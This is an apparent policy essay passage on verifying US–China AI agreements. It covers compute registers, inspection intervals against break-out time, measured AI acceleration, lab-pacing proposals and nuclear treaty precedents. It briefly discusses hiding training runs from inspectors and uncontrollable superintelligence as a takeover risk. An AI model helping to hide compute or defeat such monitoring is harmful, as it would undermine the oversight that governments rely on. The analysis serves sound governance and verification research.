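A treaty that needs a unanimous vote or a new ratification for every change will soon be out of date. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a technical change to the annexes is approved if the executive council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days. The Montreal Protocol goes further. It lets a two-thirds majority tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits bind even the members that voted against them.

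The United States and China are unlikely to let other countries outvote them on AI, but they could decide in advance what happens when they disagree. If a compute threshold stays fixed until both agree to lower it, either country can do nothing and let it become useless as training grows more efficient. If the threshold instead falls every year until both agree to stop, the agreement would stay effective even if one of them refused to act. The schedule might be too strict if training efficiency improves more slowly than expected, but the parties could correct that with a single vote.

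Scher and colleagues also specify conditions that might end the restrictions. One is that the field of alignment research has a record of solving problems over several years. Another is a global development project that works under monitoring. These conditions are sensible, but somebody would have to judge whether they had been met, and a country that expected to benefit from ending the restrictions would judge generously.

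### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Diplomacy in 2026 has produced talks about AI, but no limits or inspections. After President Trump visited Beijing in May, China announced a government dialogue on AI as an outcome of the summit. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that the United States had issued no matching statement.

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to issue a joint statement on the subject after their September meeting.

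In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) compares what each government published after that White House meeting. The American fact sheet lists a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese account, which is less specific, says that the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and that AI must stay under human control.

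Neither the dialogue nor the channel includes verification or enforcement. Lonergan therefore treats them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid escalating by accident. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends using the dialogue for "AI safety in parallel", in which each country improves its own safety work and shares selected warnings and testing methods. This approach is much easier than a treaty because neither side has to prove anything, but neither side can tell whether the other is holding back.

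Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* reports that Trump spoke of agreement on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, again called for human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. By contrast, when Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, the White House published the commitment.

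Some Chinese experts favour much more than dialogue. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong calls for rigorous tests before a model's release and tamper-evident records of what it does afterwards. Dong argues that cryptographic proofs would mean outsiders didn't have to take a developer's word for these records. The proposal is close to what Western researchers suggest, but it doesn't commit the Chinese government, and a Chinese regulator could adopt all of it without admitting a foreign inspector.

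### Why a leading country might refuse

Daley's bargain appeals to countries that fear surprise and doubt that a small lead will last. A country that expects its lead to bring a lasting and decisive advantage has no reason to join, because giving warning would help its rival respond. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how such an advantage might arise, for instance if superintelligence could defeat an enemy's cyber defences and disable its command systems.

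The leader's decision depends on the payoffs and on the chance, p, that its lead would last. Suppose it would gain 100 from a lasting monopoly, lose 20 from an inconclusive race and gain 10 from an agreement. Racing is then worth 100p − 20(1 − p), or 120p − 20, so the leader prefers the agreement only if p is below 25%. Perfect inspections wouldn't change this, because the calculation already assumes that nobody cheats.

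Friedman makes the same objection to Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that monitoring can reveal a breach but can't give a government a reason to stay in the agreement as its leaders and relative power change. Daley accepts the point and assumes that a shared interest exists.

Scher and colleagues reply that the interest exists but leaders haven't recognised it. If nobody can control a superintelligence, whoever builds it first loses along with everyone else. Suppose, in the same example, that racing also carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would lower the leader's payoff by 500, and that the agreement would prevent it. Racing is then worth 50 less, and the leader prefers the agreement whenever p is below about 67%. An agreement that only gave warning of large training runs might not prevent the catastrophe, so this argument supports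 limiting them.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how dangerous superintelligence would be and how long a lead would last. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept a halt. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding stricter rules as concern grows. This approach seems right, provided the early steps are useful even without the later ones.

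In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that the United States should refuse any such agreement because China would cheat and is behind in AI. The risk of cheating is an argument for better verification, or for starting with rules whose breach would do little damage. China being behind is a stronger reason to refuse if AI soon starts to speed up AI research, because a lead of a few months could then grow. If that doesn't happen, the United States would be signing away an advantage that might disappear anyway.

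### Whether the checks would be good enough

Kokotajlo considers Plan A technically feasible because about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that states could declare. The first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Friedman replies that many of the essential systems don't exist yet. The parties would still have to trust one another's opening declarations, the monitoring hardware and whoever settles disputes.

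The remaining 1% would be about 200,000 of today's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, twice the number that Koopmanschap and Barten think a state would find difficult to hide. Kokotajlo answers that a secret project couldn't keep pace with the open ones. This argument holds for Plan A, in which the open projects keep advancing, but not for a complete halt, in which only a secret project would be advancing.

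### An inspectorate with too much power

An inspectorate that can track every large cluster and question researchers could also help a government suppress critics or protect favoured companies. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but answer that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. They propose limiting the inspectorate through narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries.

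Their comparison is convincing only to people who think that superintelligence is likely and that its owners could control it. For anyone else, the inspectorate is the more immediate danger. The research restrictions are the most worrying because they apply to individual scientists, whereas counting chips mainly affects large companies.

Negotiators could reduce the danger by having one body gather evidence and another judge it, and by barring both from owning computing power or deciding which companies may compete. Researchers would need a right of appeal to an independent court. The more intrusive powers could expire after a few years unless the members renewed them, although a fixed expiry date would tempt anyone planning to cheat to wait until then.

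### What the nuclear analogy leaves out

Much of this design borrows from nuclear treaties, and some nuclear experts think AI researchers borrow too freely. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) ask why AI's leading figures so often compare their technology to the bomb, and what eighty years of nuclear governance can and can't teach about such a different technology. They argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons. This matters for verification because a government that can't inspect its own AI companies has little to offer a foreign government.

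Other critics think the comparison misleads governments. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* stresses that AI is a general-purpose technology. It argues that the nuclear model raises false hopes of stopping AI models from spreading and draws attention to weapons at the expense of economic uses. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, also believes that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

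Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that states had to negotiate the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved disagreement about where that line was. The paper therefore disputes the usual contrast, in which nuclear technology has a clear line and AI has none. States also adopted the rules they could agree on, which weren't always the most reliable, and AI negotiators may have to do the same with compute thresholds.

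Daley limits the analogy by borrowing nuclear methods but not nuclear strategy. Some nuclear treaties relied on each side accepting that the other could destroy it. An AI race that might give one side a lasting monopoly has no such balance. Methods for inspecting sites in third countries or discussing doubts in private can still be useful, because they don't depend on that balance.

Panda and McKeon recommend doing the technical preparation even while an agreement looks unlikely, and propose an exchange between verification experts. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured one nuclear explosion at each country's test site to compare their methods. Two years later, the two countries ratified a treaty they had signed in 1974 to limit underground tests. In an equivalent experiment for AI, American and Chinese engineers could try to detect a hidden training run in a small data centre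 they had built together.

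## The pace of AI progress and the time needed to build trust

In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions to try to rescue a treaty that was fourteen years old and that neither government had ratified. AI negotiators may have much less time because the technology is changing so quickly. Fourteen years ago, in 2012, researchers were celebrating a neural network that could sort photographs into a thousand categories.

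### How long past agreements took

The table runs from the start of serious talks to the point where checks could begin.

| Agreement | Talks began | Text agreed | Checks began | Total | Slowest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on all of a country's nuclear material | 1965 | 1968 (treaty), 1971 (inspection rules) | 1972 | 7 years | Politics |
| Additional Protocol | 1993 | 1997 | Late 1997, in one country | 4 years | Ratification elsewhere |
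| INF Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | July 1988 | 6½ years | Politics |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | 1992 | June 1997 | 17 years | Definitions, access and ratification |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 1974 | 1974, with new checks in 1990 | December 1990 | 16 years | A dispute over measurements, and ratification |

The INF talks stopped for sixteen months after American missiles arrived in Europe and the Soviet delegation walked out. Once the leaders had agreed, inspections began quickly. The United States set up an inspection agency in January 1988, and its inspectors were working in the Soviet Union by July. They started at the Votkinsk missile factory without the planned X-ray machine, which wasn't ready until 1990.

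Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention spent twelve years deciding which chemicals to list and how far inspectors could go inside private factories. The convention then couldn't take effect until 65 countries had ratified it. Even after that, the United States didn't open its commercial chemical plants to inspectors until 2000, because it hadn't finished writing its own rules. Some countries were also slow to bring the Additional Protocol on nuclear inspections into force. Australia did so within months, but most of the European Union took until 2004 and the United States until 2009.

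In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in only about a month. It banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons (the force of 150,000 tonnes of TNT). American officials later suspected that some Soviet tests exceeded this limit, partly because of geology. Shock waves travel more easily through the rock under the Soviet test site than through the rock under Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looked bigger on distant seismometers than an American one of the same size.

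The Joint Verification Experiment addressed this dispute. The two sides exploded one bomb in Nevada in August 1988 and another at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, in September. For each test, they lowered a cable into the ground near the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushed the cable, and they used the rate at which it shortened to estimate the explosion's force. Both teams then compared this figure with their seismic estimates. In 1990 the governments signed new rules that allowed both methods, and the treaty took effect that December. The experiment helped by giving the negotiators measurements that both sides had made themselves, though better relations between the superpowers also contributed.

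Some checks have started within about six weeks of the order, attack or agreement that led to them. In 1991, IAEA inspectors reached Iraq in mid-May after the Security Council ordered inspections in early April. In 2013, chemical weapons inspectors were in Damascus 41 days after a sarin attack nearby. In 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers near the Semipalatinsk nuclear test site, and the first station was running six weeks later, in July.

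In all three cases, people already had the skills and equipment they needed. Iraq had also just lost a war, and Syria faced the threat of American air strikes. The seismometer project is the most encouraging precedent for AI because nobody was coercing the superpower involved, although the scientists only recorded signals from the ground and had no right to enter secret buildings.

Panda and McKeon's point that the main obstacles to verification are political may be less true of AI. A missile inspector in 1988 could check a lot with a tape measure, but nobody has a proven device that can show a rival what a data centre has computed.

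### How fast AI is moving

According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR estimated in November that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

The main public evidence on the pace of AI progress is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. The difference could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' are.

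A doubling is therefore a reasonable central estimate, but a weak basis for precise planning. METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could support more than one interpretation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong signs of acceleration in three of four capability measures by April. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

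Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration is much clearer when unreleased models are included. An international body that watched only public releases would probably be late to notice a change of pace.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labour a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study. Capabilities depend on training compute and on better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate and the pace of overall progress doubles, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of labour, so the labour input must be four to nine times larger (2² to 3²).

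Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Cotra warns that the true figure could be much higher or lower. If it is near ten, researchers at one company are working as if they had ten days for every day a diplomat has.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI dramatically speeding up progress. Cotra thought the company had already crossed it. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed from current models.

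The hardware is growing quickly too. You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates for Epoch AI that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, quarterly sales grow during negotiations by:

growth = 2^(months of talks ÷ 9)

With a doubling every nine months, there would be about 6-fold growth over two years of talks, about 40-fold over four years, and more than 400-fold over talks as long as those that led to the first INF inspections. Chip factories and power grids probably couldn't sustain that pace, but even 6-fold growth would transform the job that inspectors had been planning for.

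The total stock of AI computing capacity, not just quarterly sales, has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Newer chips are also better suited to running AI agents. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. A treaty limit measured in arithmetic operations would have missed much of that difference.

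### Detecting a breach in time

Inspections help only if they leave time to stop a cheat. The worst case is a breach that begins the day after an inspection, so the condition is:

inspection interval + time to judge + time to respond < break-out time

Break-out time is how long a party needs to get from its first breach to a decisive gain. In the Iran talks, governments used the term for the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the 2015 deal, American officials estimated this at two or three months. The deal's limits on Iran's centrifuges and uranium stocks raised it to about a year, which gave inspectors and governments more time to act.

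For AI, nobody knows what a decisive gain would be or how long it would take. Suppose it needs a year of progress at the pace before October 2025. Suppose also that the parties need 45 days to judge the evidence and 60 days to respond, 105 days in all. What remains is the longest gap they can allow between inspections:

| Pace of research | Break-out time | Longest gap between inspections |
|---|---|---|
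| Old pace | 365 days | 260 days |
| Twice the old pace | 183 days | 78 days |
| Three times the old pace | 122 days | 17 days |

Tripling the pace of AI progress cuts the permitted gap between inspections to about one-fifteenth of its length, because diplomacy still takes just as long. At four times the original pace, the break-out time would be 91 days, which would leave too little time for diplomacy even with constant monitoring.

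Forty-five days may be too short a time to judge the evidence. METR needed eleven weeks to study one question at a company that was cooperating. If judging the evidence took that long, judging and responding together would take 137 days, which is too long for the last row of the table.

The pace could also keep rising during the breach. If research starts at twice the old pace and its speed doubles every six months, it would take about four and a half months to make a year's progress at the old pace, compared with six months if the speed stayed at double. Cotra notes that simply extrapolating compounding acceleration would give superintelligence within a year. That could happen, but a shortage of chips for experiments could slow progress. According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

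A secret project would probably move more slowly than Anthropic because it would have fewer chips for experiments and for running the AI systems that do the research. But it could start from existing models, and it may need to get only slightly ahead if everyone else has stopped. Governments should therefore estimate break-out time separately for each kind of breach. They might have a year to respond under a warning-only agreement, but only weeks under a halt that relied on catching a small hidden project at an advanced stage.

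The parties can improve their chances of responding in time by agreeing on the response beforehand. If they can judge the evidence in 14 days and temporarily shut down the suspect chips within another 10, a 60-day break-out time leaves 36 days between inspections. The earlier response time of 105 days would leave none. Responding faster increases the risk of shutting down an honest operator by mistake, so the first step should be reversible.

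### When the checks could be ready

Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on data-centre computing "within a few years" if they make a serious effort. That estimate covers building and installing special-purpose hardware and setting up a data centre, checked by both sides, for confidential calculations. They deliberately chose assumptions that make verification harder, including that developers can spread training across many sites with little loss and that algorithms may improve rapidly. They answer only "maybe" on whether states could verify a system for detecting and responding to AI emergencies, even after states had worked on it for five years.

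Cankaya wants deployment to take weeks or months once engineers have built and tested the system. This is a design requirement and doesn't predict when the system will be finished. Cankaya chose equipment that operators can add to existing servers partly because new AI hardware takes years to arrive. The parts should already have suppliers who can quickly increase production.

Baker and colleagues were more cautious in 2025, when most of the technologies in their six layers of verification still had to be built or tested against attacks. Amodo and Lucid Computing have begun to fill that gap, but a pilot on a rack of chips is far from a system that two rival states would rely on.

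These estimates are compatible because they cover different stages. Suppose development and testing take two years, negotiations take two years and installation takes six months. If the stages happen one after another, they take four and a half years, during which quarterly chip sales grow 64-fold at the current rate. If development and testing overlap fully with negotiations, the total falls to two and a half years and sales grow 10-fold.

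After installation, the parties still need a procedure for ambiguous results, which Cankaya's paper leaves open. Governments have to negotiate what to do about faults, even though engineers can measure how often they occur.

### Ways to gain time

Verification equipment should be built before there is a deal, and the nuclear test ban is the best precedent for this. In 1976 an international group of scientists began designing a network to detect explosions, and it ran three large trials between 1984 and 1995. Formal negotiations on the treaty began only in 1994 and finished in 1996. Diplomats could argue about the politics because scientists had already shown that much of the network worked. An AI equivalent would cost little compared with the data centres it might monitor, and could still be useful for domestic regulation if no treaty followed.

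**Rivals should run joint experiments.** When their engineers test the same device, they learn which of its faults are real and which objections are excuses. The Soviet Union and the United States held their 1988 tests within nine months of the summit where their leaders agreed to plan them. An AI trial could be quicker, because the parties could use ordinary chips and an open-weight model that holds no secrets. The trial wouldn't show that the device was safe around secret weights, so security tests should still follow.

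Verification should start with simple checks such as counting chips, which needs no new invention but gets harder with every year of delay. At the latest growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, waiting one year means inspectors must trace 2.6 times as much computing power in the opening inventory. Once a register covers all new chips, though, growth helps inspectors by shrinking the share of computing power in old, poorly documented chips. At the same rate, that share would be only about 15% after two years (1 ÷ 2.6²).

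A register could begin with only two countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and 10% to China. A register in those two countries would cover about four fifths of it, without waiting for the 65 ratifications that the Chemical Weapons Convention needed to enter into force.

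Domestic rules could come sooner still. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that the US government could already require its companies to slow down with little preparation. They list four options, roughly from simplest to hardest:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, for example by making companies use all their compute to serve customers;
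- minimum shares of compute for customers (perhaps 70%) and for safety work that companies publish (perhaps 25%);
- a rule that only models at least nine months old may help with AI research;
- a limit on the risk that independent assessors think each company is creating.

They would use either the second or the third option, not both. They also argue that slowing American companies would slow China, because its developers would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. This is plausible while the United States leads, but China might still close the gap. American officials would then have less reason to continue the slowdown, unless they had used the time to reach an agreement.

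**The rules could change automatically.** Besides a compute threshold that falls on a schedule, the parties could tie the frequency of inspections to an agreed measure of AI progress. If the pace of progress doubled by that measure, inspections would become more frequent without another vote. Companies might hold back their best scores to avoid extra inspections, so the measure should include tests of unreleased models.

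*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a delay of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one. Suppose a company produces such a model every 180 days. If all work on the next model stopped during the wait, each cycle would take 240 to 270 days, and progress would fall to between 67% and 75% of its former speed. The real slowdown would be smaller, because the company could keep working with its older models. The wait would still give assessors a fixed period to examine the new model. A study as long as METR's, which took eleven weeks, would need a wait of at least 77 days.

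Dean and Larsen propose limiting capability research to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027. They estimate that this would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI-driven improvement, by about a year. They describe the figure as rough and say they published the proposal quickly because the situation was urgent. They don't think a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up a more durable agreement.

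All five agreements in the table took at least four years from first talks to first checks. But a year's delay would be longer than the seven months between the signing of the INF Treaty and its first inspections. The delay would therefore be most valuable if the equipment and draft rules already existed when it began. Dean and Larsen make a similar point about their audits of compute use, that a government can write a law around the reporting system much faster if companies have already built and tested it. The January start date leaves very little time to do that.

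These delays can't simply be added together. For example, a company that has already moved most of its compute out of capability research loses less from a 90-day wait. A slowdown doesn't advance verification if engineers spend it waiting for diplomats to decide what they should build.

### Whether trust could form faster

Slow talks in the past don't prove that trust always takes years. Part of it depends on how often each side can check the other. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is cheating, and each inspection would catch a continuing breach half the time. One clean inspection lowers the suspicion to 33%, and four lower it to about 6%:

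chance of cheating after n clean inspections = 0.5ⁿ ÷ (0.5ⁿ + 1)

If trust requires four clean inspections, building it takes four years with yearly inspections and four months with monthly ones. This assumes that the inspections are independent. Twelve visits to the same building provide little evidence about a hidden site, and a clean record doesn't show what the rival will do when cheating becomes more profitable.

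A crisis can also change what leaders will accept. By August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had signed an agreement for a hotline and a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The final talks on the treaty took less than two weeks. The leaders of two countries might move just as fast if an AI accident badly frightened them, especially if it harmed both countries.

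But the test-ban talks had begun in 1958, and negotiators finished the treaty quickly partly because it left out underground tests, which would have needed inspectors. Other shocks have made cooperation harder. In 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit that might have advanced the test ban collapsed. Even a disaster that affects everyone may not produce a fast agreement. In December 2021 governments decided to negotiate a pandemic treaty, but they didn't adopt one until May 2025, and they left the rules on sharing samples of dangerous germs for later.

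An AI crisis could push governments to cooperate, or it could deepen their distrust. If an American model disabled hospitals in China, Beijing might conclude it was an attack even if Washington believed it was an accident. Panda and McKeon note that governments find it harder to set aside worst-case scenarios as the stakes rise. A tested way of examining the evidence together would help, but it would be very hard to invent one during the crisis. An accident may also come too late to prompt cooperation, if the first clear warning is a system that nobody can stop.

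AI could shorten some of the work. If it can speed up research at Anthropic, it can probably help engineers write verification software, look for ways to defeat a network tap and sort through ambiguous results. Suppose a programme needs 18 months of design and software, 12 months of physical testing and 18 months of negotiation, one after another. Making the first part ten times faster cuts the total from 48 months to about 32. That is a useful gain, but testing and negotiation would still take 30 months.

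Each side would also worry that the other's AI had hidden a flaw in the software. Each could have its own model examine it, though a small country without a strong model would have to rely on someone else's. Attackers would also have help from AI, so a device that passed its tests one year might need testing again the next. AI companies could give verification researchers early access to their strongest internal models. Otherwise, the researchers will have weaker tools than the people they are trying to check.
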